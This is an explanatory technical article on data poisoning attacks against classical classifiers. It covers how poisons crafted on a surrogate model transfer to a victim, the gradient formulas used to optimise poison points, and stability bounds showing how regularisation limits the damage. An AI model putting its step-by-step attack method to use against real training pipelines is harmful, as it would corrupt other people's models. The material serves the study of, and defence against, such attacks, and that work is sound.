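# How a victim model's complexity and regularization affect the transfer of poisoning attacks among classical learners

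## Poisoning attacks, surrogate models and regularization

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds harmful examples to a machine-learning model's training data, causing the trained model to make mistakes it would not otherwise make. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers developed one against software that generated signatures for computer worms. Since then researchers have poisoned spam filters, malware detectors, image classifiers and models trained on medical and financial records.

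The owner of a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 7s from 1s might retrain it now and then on images that the public sends in. An outsider could then add images to the database but not change the ones already there. Services that gather malware samples from web repositories or honeypots (decoy machines that attract attacks) are open to outsiders in the same way, as Biggio, Nelson and Laskov pointed out in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012).

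They then measured how much damage one added image can do. They trained a classifier on 100 images of two digits from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits at 28 by 28 pixels. The attack started with a copy of a real image under the wrong label, such as a 7 labelled as a 1, and adjusted its pixels step by step to increase the classifier's error. In the runs they show, adjusting the pixels of one such image raised the error from 2–5%, which already includes the effect of the wrong label, to 15–20%. However, a single point has unusual influence among only 100 clean ones, and when they repeated the attack with more points, the error varied a good deal between draws of the data.

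### What the attacker wants and knows

The digit attack is availability poisoning, in which an attacker adds training points so that the trained model, the victim, makes more errors on ordinary test data. The attacker does not care which 7s the victim gets wrong, as long as it gets many wrong.

Other attacks have narrower aims. In targeted poisoning, the attacker picks a few test inputs in advance and tries to make the victim misclassify only those. In *Witches' Brew* (2020), this attacker can modify training data within limits but cannot modify the test inputs. A backdoor attacker needs to modify both. The attacker plants a trigger in some of the training data, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, and later adds the same trigger to any input that the victim should misclassify. An evasion attacker changes only a test input, so that an already trained model misclassifies it. Availability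 poisoning is the easiest poisoning attack to notice, because an owner who tracks test accuracy will usually see it fall, as NIST observes.

Terminology varies between papers. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) reserves "availability attack" for perturbing an entire training set and uses "indiscriminate data poisoning" for attacks that may add new samples. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2019), which reports the largest set of experiments on the transfer of availability poisoning, uses "availability" for attacks that add points. It also calls the victim model the "target", a usage unrelated to targeted poisoning.

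The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the goal. Demontis and colleagues divide this knowledge into four parts: the training data, the features that represent each input, the learning algorithm with its training objective, and the parameters that training produced. A white-box attacker knows all four and computes the poisons against the victim itself. The 2012 digit attack is white-box, since Biggio and colleagues assumed the attacker knew the learner's training set. They called that assumption generally unrealistic and suggested that a real attacker could use other data from the same distribution instead.

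A transfer attacker knows the victim's feature representation (for images, that the inputs are pixels) but not its training set, learner or parameters, and cannot query the victim. The attacker can collect similar data, ideally from the same source as the victim's. The attacker trains a surrogate, or stand-in model, on this data, computes poisons that damage the surrogate, and submits them in the hope that they damage the victim too. The transfer error is the victim's error on clean test data after it has trained with those poisons. Demontis and colleagues call this setting black-box. NIST classifies it as gray-box, and describes transfer from a surrogate as the most popular way to produce availability poisons in gray-box settings.

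This attacker still has some advantages that a real one might lack. It controls the labels, whereas in malware classification they often come from anti-virus engines, and an outsider who submits a file can't set them. It can also add a large number of poisons. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning research, criticizes work in which the attacker controls almost the whole training set. Demontis and colleagues assume far less control, but their largest attacks on digits still add 125 poisons to 500 clean images, a fifth of the final training set.

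### The learners and their penalties

Most of the evidence concerns five kinds of classifier, all of them small by current standards.

A linear support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes using a flat boundary with a wide margin. Its loss, the hinge loss, is zero for a training point on the correct side and outside the margin, and increases linearly as the point moves past the margin toward the wrong side. The boundary depends only on a subset of the training points, called the support vectors. Each point has a coefficient in the solution between zero and a constant C, according to *Support Vector Machines*, a guide from the scikit-learn software library. C therefore caps the coefficient of any one point, clean or poisoned.

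An SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel can learn curved boundaries. It scores a new input by its similarity to the support vectors. The similarity between two points x and x′ is exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), which decreases with distance. A larger γ makes similarity decrease faster, so each training point influences a smaller region.

Logistic regression is also linear. It converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability, and its loss is high when the model gives the correct class a low probability.

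The ridge classifier treats classification as regression. It codes the two classes as −1 and +1, fits a linear function to these labels by penalized least squares, and predicts the class from the sign of the output.

In this literature, a two-layer neural network has two hidden layers between input and output. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and sets negative results to zero. Stacked together, the layers can represent curved decision boundaries. Demontis and colleagues used 200 units per layer in the networks they poisoned.

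Training follows the same pattern in all five cases. The learner picks the weights w that minimize a loss on the training data plus a penalty on large weights. For SVMs and logistic regression the usual form is

$$\min_w \; C\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(y_i, x_i, w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where ℓ is the loss on one example and n is the number of examples. The ridge classifier puts its constant on the other term:

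$$\min_w \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - w^\top x_i)^2 + \alpha\lVert w\rVert^2$$

Both formulas leave out the intercept for brevity. For neural networks, the constant also multiplies the penalty and is called weight decay or written as λ.

Only the balance between the two terms matters. Raising C increases the influence of training errors relative to the penalty, which weakens regularization, while raising α or λ strengthens it. In *plot_mlp_alpha.py*, an example script for scikit-learn, Laradji plots a small network's decision boundaries at several penalty strengths and explains that a heavier penalty encourages smaller weights and a less curved boundary. Too heavy a penalty can make a model useless. In scikit-learn's *Scaling the regularization parameter for SVCs*, a demonstration with a linear SVM and a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, a small enough C drives every weight to zero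 and accuracy falls to chance, so poisoning could do little further harm.

### Complexity, and why C and α do not compare

Demontis and colleagues define a model's complexity as its capacity to fit the training data. Regularization is one way to control it; the number of neurons in a network is another. They insist that complexity only makes sense as a comparison between models from the same learning algorithm, and for each algorithm they trained a high-complexity version (H) and a low-complexity version (L). These are the settings for their poisoning experiments on digits:

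| Learner | Constant | H: weak regularization | L: strong regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | C | 100 | 0.01 |
| SVM with RBF kernel (γ = 0.01) | C | 100 | 1 |
| Logistic regression | C | 10 | 0.01 |
| Ridge classifier | α | 10 | 100 |
| Two-layer network | weight decay | 0 | 0.01 |

Putting the rows on one scale would require converting C into α. The conversion rule depends on how the formula is written: whether it halves the penalty, and whether it sums or averages the losses. Dividing the SVM objective by C leaves the sum of losses plus ‖w‖²/(2C), which suggests α = 1/(2C), and scikit-learn's *sklearn.linear_model.RidgeClassifier* gives the same rule. The library's guide to SVMs gives C = 1/α for ridge regression, and scikit-learn's *Linear Models* gives either α = 1/C or α = 1/(nC), depending on the model.

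Converting the regularization parameter does not make the learners equally complex, because their losses differ. By the first rule, the strongly regularized linear SVM in the table, with C = 0.01, corresponds to a ridge classifier with α = 50. The hinge loss is zero for points on the correct side of the margin, while squared error grows with the square of the prediction's distance from the label, even when the point is far out on the correct side. The same penalty therefore leads to different weights in each learner. With the RBF kernel, the penalty also applies in a different feature space.

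The difference in regularization strength between H and L also varies by learner. The two linear SVMs differ by a factor of 10,000 in C, and the two ridge classifiers differ by a factor of ten in α. A larger difference in poisoning results between the two SVMs than between the two ridge classifiers would therefore not by itself show that SVMs are more sensitive to regularization.

Even within one learner, the same C regularizes more weakly when the training set is larger, because the sum of losses grows with every added example and the penalty does not. In their digit experiments, Demontis and colleagues trained on 5,900 images to study evasion and 500 to study poisoning, but set C to 0.01 for the strongly regularized linear SVM in both. Relative to the average loss per image, the penalty was therefore about twelve times as heavy in the poisoning experiment as in the evasion experiment.

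### The attack as a two-level problem

An availability attacker wants to find the training point that does the most harm, but the harm only appears after training. Every candidate point leads to a different trained model, and the attacker has to judge the candidate by the model it leads to. This puts one optimization inside another. In the inner problem the learner minimizes its training loss, penalty included, on the polluted training set. In the outer problem the attacker moves the poisoned point so as to maximize the resulting model's loss on a clean validation set. For one poisoned point with features x_c and label y_c,

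$$\max_{x_c} \; L(D_{\text{val}}, w^\star) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^\star \in \arg\min_w \; \mathcal{L}\big(D_{\text{tr}} \cup \{(x_c, y_c)\},\, w\big)$$

Here L is the loss on the validation data without the penalty, and 𝓛 is the full training objective with it. The point x_c is not in the validation data, so it affects the outer loss only through the trained weights w*. The attacker adjusts the point's features but keeps its label fixed. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) notes that the targeted version is two nested minimizations, because the attacker wants a low loss on the chosen inputs with the attacker's preferred labels.

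Gradient methods solve the problem in small steps. The attacker starts from a mislabelled copy of a real example, trains the model with that point included, and computes the poisoning gradient, the direction in feature space that raises the validation loss fastest. The attacker moves the point a step in that direction, pulls it back if it has left the permitted range (a pixel cannot be brighter than white), retrains, and repeats until the loss stops rising. To place many poisons, the attacker can optimize them one after another. In the experiments of Demontis and colleagues, the search typically converged after about a hundred iterations. It finds a good local maximum, which may not be the global one. They ran the attack on SVMs, logistic regression and ridge classifiers but not on neural networks, because a network's inner training problem has many local minima, which makes an efficient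 gradient attack hard to design. They therefore tested networks only as victims of poisons computed on simpler surrogates.

In a transfer attack, the attacker solves both levels of the poisoning problem using the surrogate's training data, learner and penalty. The victim's own C, α or λ enters only afterwards, when its owner trains on the real data with the finished poisons mixed in. A stronger penalty should limit how far those poisons can push the victim's weights, but it also limits how firmly the clean data can hold them in place. Demontis and colleagues concluded that low-complexity victims are less vulnerable, based on comparing two versions of one learner. An owner choosing a value of C, or an attacker guessing it, needs to know whether the conclusion extends beyond that comparison, so that the victim's regularization predicts how much transferred poisons will hurt it.

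## Theory from gradients: which quantities predict transfer

The attacker computes the poisoning gradient on the surrogate to find a direction in which to move a poisoned point. The gradient computed on the victim gives the rate at which the victim's loss rises as the point moves. The gradient's formula includes the model's penalty term, so it should show how regularization affects a victim.

### Deriving the poisoning gradient

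Since a poisoned point affects the validation loss only through the trained weights w*, the chain rule splits the gradient into two factors:

$$\nabla_{x_c} L = \left(\frac{\partial w^\star}{\partial x_c}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_w L$$

The factor ∇_w L is easy to compute because it only requires running the validation data through the trained model. The other factor, how the weights w* change as the point x_c moves, is harder to compute because training is an optimization, and for most learners no explicit formula gives w* in terms of x_c.

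Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, set out the standard way around this. When training has reached its minimum, the gradient of the training objective with respect to the weights is zero. This is the stationarity condition:

$$\nabla_w \mathcal{L}\big(D_{\text{tr}} \cup \{(x_c, y_c)\},\, w^\star\big) = 0$$

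If the attacker moves x_c slightly and retrains, the condition holds again at the new weights. The left-hand side therefore stays at zero while x_c and w* change together, so its total derivative with respect to x_c must also be zero:

$$\nabla_{x_c}\nabla_w \mathcal{L} + \left(\frac{\partial w^\star}{\partial x_c}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_w^2 \mathcal{L} = 0$$

The first term is the direct effect of moving the point, which disturbs the balance that training had reached. The second is the effect of the weights adjusting, which restores it. The matrix ∇²_w 𝓛 is the Hessian. It holds the second derivatives of the training objective and describes how steeply that objective rises as the weights leave the minimum. Solving for the response of the weights and substituting it into the chain rule gives the poisoning gradient:

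$$\nabla_{x_c} L = -\,(\nabla_{x_c}\nabla_w \mathcal{L})\,(\nabla_w^2 \mathcal{L})^{-1}\,\nabla_w L$$

From left to right, the first factor is the change in the training loss gradient with respect to the weights when the poisoning point moves. The second, the inverse Hessian, converts that into a change in the weights, and the third is the effect of the weight change on the validation loss. A kernel SVM has one more term because its output on a validation point also depends directly on how similar that point is to the poisoning point.

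The derivation requires an invertible Hessian and training that runs close to the exact minimum. Muñoz-González and colleagues warn that if training stops too early, the computed gradient may be inaccurate.

In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) arrived at the same inverse-Hessian expression to identify the training examples responsible for a given prediction. They describe the inverse Hessian as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points. If a point pulls the weights in a direction in which the other points vary little, the weights can move far because this hardly raises the loss on those points.

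### The penalty in the Hessian

The penalty is part of the training objective, so its second derivative is part of the Hessian. For logistic regression with the constant C on the loss, and leaving out the intercept,

$$\nabla_w^2 \mathcal{L} = C\sum_{i} z_i\, x_i x_i^\top + I, \qquad z_i = \sigma_i(1-\sigma_i)$$

where σ_i is the probability that the model gives to the correct label of point i. The sum is the resistance of the data. Points that the model is unsure about contribute most to it, since z_i peaks at σ_i = 0.5. The identity matrix I comes from the penalty ½‖w‖² and adds the same resistance in every direction.

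The Hessian is C Σ z_i x_i x_iᵀ + I, and the poisoned point's pull on the weights also has a factor of C. Dividing both by C removes the factor from the pull and turns the Hessian into Σ z_i x_i x_iᵀ + I/C. Stronger regularization lowers C and so raises I/C. When C is small enough for I/C to dominate, the weights' response to the poisoned point shrinks in proportion to C.

The effect can level off when C is large. In directions where the training data vary a lot, the data term then dominates, and raising C further changes little. However, the digit experiments of 2019 trained on only 500 images with 784 pixels each, so there are more than 280 directions in which the training images do not vary at all. In those directions, only the penalty limits how far a poison can push the weights, and without it the Hessian would not be invertible.

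The logistic version for availability poisoning comes from *On the Intriguing Connections of Regularization, Input Gradients and Transferability* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018), which they published in revised form in 2019. Their printed formula has an extra factor of C, equivalent to multiplying the validation loss by C. This factor doesn't change the gradient's direction, but it would make the gradient's size rise with C for a reason unrelated to training, so it is best left out when comparing sizes across values of C.

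A ridge classifier with one weight and no intercept is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose there are nine clean training points, some at x = 1 with label +1 and the others at x = −1 with label −1. The attacker copies a point at x = 1 and labels it −1. The validation set is a single point at x = 1 with label +1. Training then gives

$$w^\star = \frac{9 - x_c}{9 + x_c^2 + \alpha}$$

The two values of α from the digit experiments, 10 and 100, lead to the following values at the poison's starting position:

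| Quantity at x_c = 1 | α = 10 | α = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weight | 0.400 | 0.073 |
| Extra pull when the point moves | 3.60 | 2.29 |
| Hessian | 40 | 220 |
| Slope of the validation loss in w | −1.20 | −1.85 |
| Poisoning gradient | 0.108 | 0.019 |

The heavier penalty makes the Hessian 5.5 times as large and cuts the poisoning gradient to less than a fifth of its value under the lighter penalty. The slope of the validation loss is steeper for the strongly regularized victim, because its output of 0.07 is further from the correct label of +1, but the pull is weaker. In this example these two changes nearly cancel, so the gradient shrinks mainly because the Hessian is larger.

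### The SVM formula and the cap C

Biggio and colleagues had derived the gradient for SVMs in 2012, by a route that shows the role of C more directly. A linear SVM's weight vector is w = Σ a_i y_i x_i, where a_i is the coefficient of training point i, capped at C. (Most papers write this coefficient, known as the dual weight, as α, which here stands for the ridge penalty.)

Training points outside the margin on the correct side have a coefficient of 0 and no influence on the boundary. Points exactly on the margin usually have a coefficient between 0 and C. Points inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary have a coefficient of C.

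When the poison moves a little, the points on the margin must stay exactly on it. That requirement is the SVM's counterpart of the stationarity condition, and differentiating it shows how the other coefficients and the intercept adjust. The result is

$$\nabla_{x_c} L = -\,a_c \sum_{k}\left(\frac{\partial Q_{kc}}{\partial x_c} + M_k \frac{\partial Q_{sc}}{\partial x_c}\right)$$

The sum runs over validation points with a positive hinge loss. Q_kc is the similarity between validation point k and the poison, multiplied by both labels, and Q_sc is the same quantity for each point s on the margin. M_k collects the effects of the margin points' adjustment. The whole sum is multiplied by a_c, the poison's coefficient.

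A mislabelled copy of a typical image starts on the wrong side of the boundary, so its coefficient is C. Moving it by a small step δ changes the weight vector by Cδ, with the sign of its label, before the points on the margin adjust. The general formula would give the same factor C, because the hinge loss is piecewise linear and has no curvature away from the margin, so the Hessian is the identity matrix from the penalty.

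The coefficient can be smaller than its cap, however. If C is large enough for the SVM to fit every training point, including the poison, the data determine the coefficients, and raising C further does not change them. In the weakly regularized linear SVM of the digit experiments, the poison's coefficient may therefore be far below its cap of 100. Demontis and colleagues extend the link between regularization and gradient size from evasion to poisoning on the grounds that the factor a_c is larger in a weakly regularized SVM. This is a good reason to expect a difference between versions with C at 100 and 0.01, but it does not establish how large the difference should be or whether every step in between matters.

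### Climbing the gradient

With the gradient in hand, each step of the attacker's search is the update

$$x_c \leftarrow \Pi\big(x_c + \eta\,\nabla_{x_c} L\big)$$

Here η is the step size, and Π projects the result back into the permitted range. For images, Π sets any pixel value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1.

Biggio and colleagues scaled the gradient to length one and used a small fixed step, because their formula holds only while no training point moves from one of the three groups to another, and a large step could move several. If the poison ends up outside the margin on the correct side for its label, its coefficient falls to zero, the gradient vanishes and the attack stops making progress. They therefore recommend starting from a point well away from that region. Demontis and colleagues replaced the fixed step with a line search, which tries different step lengths at each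 iteration and so needs fewer iterations.

Biggio and colleagues ran the search on two-dimensional data with 25 training points per class, where they could compute the validation loss for every possible position of the poisoning point. With an RBF kernel, the search reached a good local maximum. With a linear kernel, it ended at a corner of the permitted square, because the loss kept increasing with distance. The permitted range therefore does much to limit an attack on a linear SVM.

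Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023) point out in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* that the attacker's problem is generally non-convex even when the victim's training problem is convex. The attacker's search can therefore stop at a local maximum, and two attackers who start from different images or use different surrogates can end up with quite different poisons.

In *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, Mei and Zhu (2015) give a general form of the same method, which can serve other goals. The attacker replaces the inner training problem with its optimality conditions, differentiates those, takes a projected gradient step and retrains. Mei and Zhu derive the attack for SVMs, logistic regression and linear regression. Their attacker edits existing training data instead of adding points, and tries to bring the trained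 weights close to a chosen target with as little editing as possible.

In one experiment, the attacker wanted a logistic regression spam filter to ignore the word "credit". The training data were 4,601 emails with 57 features each. Setting the "credit" feature to zero in every email achieves this, but the total editing measures 390. The gradient attack reached the same weights with total editing of 232, by lowering the feature in spam and raising it in legitimate mail.

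The attack in this experiment aims for certain weights rather than a higher error, so the experiment provides little evidence about availability poisoning. But the formula for how the weights respond to the data does not depend on the attacker's goal. Mei and Zhu also found that the regularization constant appears on the diagonal of the logistic Hessian, which they note is positive definite and therefore invertible.

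Inverting the Hessian becomes impractical for larger models because the time required grows with the cube of the number of weights. Training a neural network close enough to an exact minimum may also take too much computation. Muñoz-González and colleagues avoided both problems by running a fixed number of training steps and differentiating backward through them. This let them compute poisons directly against a network with ten hidden units, as well as against linear classifiers.

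### From the surrogate to the victim

A poisoning gradient describes only one model, so analyzing transfer requires two gradients: the surrogate's, which the attacker follows, and the victim's, which determines how the victim's loss changes. Demontis and colleagues connected the two with a short calculation, which they first wrote for evasion.

Take a test input x with label y, a victim with weights w and a surrogate with weights ŵ. The attacker may change x by a perturbation δ whose length is at most ε, the budget. For a small perturbation, the victim's loss is approximately linear:

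$$\ell(y, x+\delta, w) \approx \ell(y, x, w) + \delta^\top \nabla_x \ell(y, x, w)$$

The attacker cannot compute the gradient on the right, because it belongs to the victim. The best available move is to increase the surrogate's loss as much as possible. Under the same linear approximation, that means spending the entire budget in the direction of the surrogate's gradient:

$$\hat\delta = \varepsilon\, \frac{\nabla_x \ell(y, x, \hat w)}{\lVert \nabla_x \ell(y, x, \hat w)\rVert}$$

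Substituting this perturbation into the victim's loss gives the increase that the transferred attack causes:

$$\Delta\ell = \varepsilon\, \frac{\nabla_x \ell(y, x, \hat w)^\top\, \nabla_x \ell(y, x, w)}{\lVert \nabla_x \ell(y, x, \hat w)\rVert} = \varepsilon \cdot S \cdot R \;\le\; \varepsilon \cdot S$$

S is the length of the victim's gradient, and R is the cosine of the angle between the victim's and surrogate's gradients. A cosine is never greater than 1, so the increase is at most ε times S. A white-box attacker reaches that limit because the surrogate is the victim itself, which makes the angle zero. R is therefore the fraction of the white-box damage that transfers.

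Suppose the surrogate's gradient is (3, 4), with length 5, and the budget is 1, so the attacker's step is (0.6, 0.8). If the victim's gradient is (2, 0), the step raises the victim's loss by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, compared with 2 for a white-box attack. If a more strongly regularized version of the victim has the gradient (0.5, 0), the same step raises its loss by only 0.3. The alignment is 0.6 in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from S, the length of the victim's gradient.

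In this approximation, the length of the surrogate's gradient does not affect the result. A surrogate with the gradient (30, 40) would lead to the same step, because the attacker uses the full budget either way. Regularizing the surrogate can therefore change the result only by changing the direction of its gradient.

The budget can instead limit the change to each feature separately. If that limit is 1, the best step against the same surrogate is (1, 1), which uses only the signs of the gradient. This step raises the first victim's loss by 2, as much as a white-box attack could under the same limit, although the angle between the gradients has not changed. The cosine is therefore the exact measure of alignment only when the budget limits the perturbation's Euclidean length.

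### Size, alignment and variability

To S and R, Demontis and colleagues add a third quantity, V, the variability of the surrogate's loss. Here E_D averages over different training sets that the attacker might have drawn for the surrogate:

| Metric | Formula | Describes | Comparable across learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size S | $\lVert \nabla_x \ell(y,x,w)\rVert$ | Victim | No |
| Gradient alignment R | $\dfrac{\nabla_x \ell(y,x,\hat w)^\top \nabla_x \ell(y,x,w)}{\lVert \nabla_x \ell(y,x,\hat w)\rVert\,\lVert \nabla_x \ell(y,x,w)\rVert}$ | Surrogate and victim as a pair | Yes |
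| Loss variability V | $E_D[\ell(y,x,\hat w)^2] - E_D[\ell(y,x,\hat w)]^2$ | Surrogate | No |

V rests on a separate argument about local maxima, not on the calculation above. If the surrogate's loss changes a lot when the attacker draws a different training set, the best attack points probably move too, so a point that works well against one surrogate may work poorly against the victim. A weakly regularized surrogate should have a higher V because it fits the quirks of its own training data.

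For poisoning, the validation loss L(D_val, w) replaces ℓ in all three formulas, and the gradients become poisoning gradients. Each metric depends on where the attack point starts, so the experiments average it over many starting positions.

Only two of the metrics, S and R, matter when comparing victims. If an attacker sends the same poisons to a weakly and a strongly regularized victim, V and the budget are the same for both, so the predicted ratio of harm is one victim's S times R divided by the other's. The argument for regularization depends mainly on S, which the penalty tends to reduce.

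However, changing the penalty also changes the direction of the victim's gradient, and the derivation does not determine whether R rises or falls. In the numerical example, a regularized victim whose gradient had shrunk to length 1.2 but now pointed exactly along (3, 4) would lose as much as the original victim, because its S would be 40% lower but its R would have risen from 0.6 to 1. This could happen if the attacker happened to pick a surrogate with a similar penalty. S alone indicates how much damage a white-box attacker could do, and a transfer attacker may fall short of that by different amounts for different victims.

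Alignment is also the hardest metric for an attacker to check, because computing it requires the victim's gradient, which a transfer attacker does not have. Researchers who can see both models can use it afterwards to study why an attack transferred.

### Weak points in the argument

Replacing the evasion loss with the poisoning loss is a smaller change in the derivation than in practice. In evasion, the victim's weights stay fixed while the input moves, so for a linear classifier and the study's evasion loss (the model's output, with its sign reversed for the positive class), the linear approximation is exact at any distance. In poisoning, moving the point changes the weights, so even a linear victim responds nonlinearly. In the ridge formula, for example, x_c appears in both the numerator and the denominator.

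The budget ε also lacks a clear meaning in poisoning. Evasion experiments fix ε in advance, whereas a poisoning attack is limited by the number of poisons and the permitted range of each feature. Demontis and colleagues acknowledge that poisoning does not necessarily need a limit on distance from the starting point. The formula also covers only one poison at a time. After the first few dozen poisons, the victim's weights and Hessian differ from the clean-data values at which S and R would have been computed.

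Demontis and colleagues suggest that the linear approximation may hold over longer distances for strongly regularized models, because their functions curve less. The ridge example is consistent with this. If the poison moves from x_c = 1 to x_c = 9 with α = 10, the predicted rise in validation loss, based on the gradient at the start, is 0.86. The actual rise is 0.64, so the prediction is 35% too high. With α = 100, the predicted rise is 0.154 and the actual rise is 0.140, an error of 10%. Farther out, with α = 10, the loss stops rising at x_c = 19 and then falls, while the linear estimate keeps rising.

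However, attacks on strongly regularized models have to move the points further. Demontis and colleagues found that poisoned digits computed against weakly regularized SVMs had barely changed from the starting images, while those computed against strongly regularized SVMs were visibly distorted. So the approximation is better for strongly regularized models, but attacks on them also need it to hold over larger distances.

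Koh and Liang tested first-order estimates using logistic regression trained on 55,000 MNIST images. They used the inverse-Hessian formula to predict how removing a single training image would change the loss on a test image, then removed it and retrained. For the 500 images with the largest predicted effects, the predictions closely matched the actual changes. But removing one image in 55,000 is a far smaller change than adding 125 poisons to 500 clean images, and there is no comparable check for the larger change. A bound that holds for a poison anywhere in the permitted range needs a different kind of proof, based on the stability of the learner.

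In some poisoning experiments by Demontis and colleagues, poisons computed on a surrogate raised the victim's error more than poisons computed on the victim, although under the bound a transferred attack can at best equal a white-box one. They suggest that a smoother surrogate can lead the search to a better local maximum than the victim's own gradient would. This does not contradict the bound, which concerns the best small step from a given starting point, but a poison's final position after a hundred or so steps can matter more than the direction of its first step.

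S is also hard to compare across learners, because it has the units of the loss. Multiplying a loss by ten multiplies S by ten without changing any predictions. Hinge loss, logistic loss and squared error have different scales, so a larger S for a ridge classifier than for an SVM doesn't necessarily mean that the ridge classifier is more vulnerable. When Demontis and colleagues ran evasion attacks on digit classifiers, weakly regularized logistic regression had the largest S but was not the easiest to fool. They compare S only between versions of one learner, and V has the same limitation. R has no units, because the division removes both lengths.

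Even within one learner, a smaller rise in loss need not mean fewer errors. In the ridge example, the classifier gets every clean point right when its weight is positive and every one wrong when it is negative. A stronger penalty shrinks the weight, which lowers S, but the weight still changes sign at x_c = 9 whatever the value of α. Moving the poison to that position raises the validation loss by 0.64 for the weakly regularized victim and by 0.14 for the strongly regularized one, but both misclassify every clean point once the poison moves past it.

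The example is extreme because a single weight can change only in size and sign. With hundreds of features, the penalty also changes the direction of the weight vector, which alters predictions. Still, part of any measured drop in S may come only from the weight vector getting shorter, and the drop would then overstate how much the penalty protects the model.

Some evidence suggests that loss is a reasonable stand-in for classification error when an attacker is choosing where to place a poisoning point. In the two-dimensional plots of Biggio and colleagues, the hinge loss closely followed the classification error as the point's position varied. Muñoz-González and colleagues found the same for the logistic loss on a synthetic three-class problem. Both comparisons hold the victim's regularization fixed, so they don't show whether a stronger penalty reduces the number of errors. Testing that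 requires training victims with weaker and stronger penalties on the same poisoning points and counting each one's errors.

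## Theory from stability: how far poisons can move a regularized model

The gradient argument describes one small step by one poison. Regularization also limits how far poisons can move the model, for any number of poisons anywhere in the permitted range. This limit holds whether the attacker computed the poisons on a surrogate or on the victim, or drew them at random.

### A limit on the weights

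The derivation and figures in this part are original, though each step is standard. Let w₀ be the weights that the victim learns from clean data alone, and w₁ the weights it learns after an attacker adds m poisons. The clean training objective is

$$F(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(y_i, x_i, w)$$

The losses are convex, so the penalty makes F curve upward at least as steeply as ½‖w‖² in every direction. This property is called strong convexity. It means that the slope of F at any point is at least as large as the distance from the minimum:

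$$\lVert \nabla F(w_1)\rVert \ge \lVert w_1 - w_0\rVert$$

At w₁ the full objective, poisons included, has zero gradient. The pull of the clean data and the penalty therefore exactly balances the pull of the poisons:

$$\nabla F(w_1) = -\,C\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_w \ell(y_j, x_j, w_1)$$

The hinge and logistic losses never change faster than the model's output does, so the gradient of one poison's loss is no longer than the poison's feature vector. (At the hinge loss's kink, a subgradient takes the gradient's place.) If no poison has a norm above B, the two lines combine into

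$$\lVert w_1 - w_0\rVert \le C\,m\,B$$

In the digit experiments of Demontis and colleagues, the largest attacks add 125 poisons. Each poison has 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1, so its norm is at most B = √784 = 28, the norm of an all-white image. The shift is therefore at most 35 for the linear SVM with C = 0.01 and 350,000 for the one with C = 100.

The penalty also limits the length of the weight vector itself, which often gives a tighter bound. With all weights at zero, every training point has a hinge loss of 1, so the objective equals Cn. The trained model's objective can be no higher, so ‖w‖ is at most √(2Cn). *Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) proves a general version of this bound. For C = 0.01, the length is at most 3.2 with 500 clean images and 3.5 with 625 images in total, so the two weight vectors are at most 6.7 apart.

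Both limits extend to the other convex learners, leaving out their intercepts:

| Learner | Constant | Limit from the poisons' pull | Limit from the weights' length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM, L | C = 0.01 | 35 | 6.7 |
| Linear SVM, H | C = 100 | 350,000 | 670 |
| RBF SVM, L | C = 1 | 125 | 67 |
| RBF SVM, H | C = 100 | 12,500 | 670 |
| Logistic regression, L | C = 0.01 | 35 | 5.6 |
| Logistic regression, H | C = 10 | 35,000 | 176 |
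| Ridge classifier, L | α = 100 | none of this form | 4.7 |
| Ridge classifier, H | α = 10 | none of this form | 15 |

For the RBF kernel, B is 1 for any pixel values, because every point has a similarity of 1 to itself. Squared error has no maximum slope, so poisons can shift a ridge classifier more the further it is from fitting them.

The length limit is smaller in every row with both limits. It grows with the square root of C, so it differs between the two linear SVMs by a factor of 100 instead of 10,000. The other limit is useful when there are few poisons. At C = 0.01, it allows each poison to move the linear SVM by at most 0.28, so it is the tighter limit for up to 22 poisons.

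These results are upper bounds on the damage poisoning can do. A high bound doesn't show that an attacker can cause that much damage to a victim model, which can only be established by measuring the model's errors under attack.

The limit does not apply to an unpenalized intercept. Suppose 500 clean images are split evenly between two digits, and the penalty is so heavy that the weights are almost zero. The intercept then decides every prediction. Adding 125 poisons with the same label gives that label a majority of 375 to 250, so the victim assigns it to every test image and gets half of them wrong, although its weights have barely moved. Bousquet and Elisseeff leave the intercept out of their SVM results and call its inclusion an open question.

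This kind of limit does not apply to neural networks either, because their training objective is not convex. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) points out that an attacker could try to steer training into a bad local minimum.

### Stability and influence functions

Bousquet and Elisseeff wanted to know how far a model's training error can differ from its error on new data. They call a learner uniformly stable with constant β if removing any one training example changes the loss on any possible test point by at most β. For a learner that minimizes the average loss plus λ‖w‖², they prove that

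$$\beta \le \frac{\sigma^2\kappa^2}{2\lambda n}$$

Here κ is the largest norm of a data point and σ is the maximum slope of the loss, which is 1 for the hinge loss. An intermediate step in the proof shows that removing one example moves the weights by at most κσ/(2λn). Since C = 1/(2λn) in this notation, this bound is CB for the hinge loss, and applying it to each of the m poisons in turn gives CmB.

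Bousquet and Elisseeff defined stability with random sampling in mind, but their definition covers every training set and every example, including those chosen by an attacker. They also note that a stable learner has to accept a significant number of errors on its training data in return for a simpler function.

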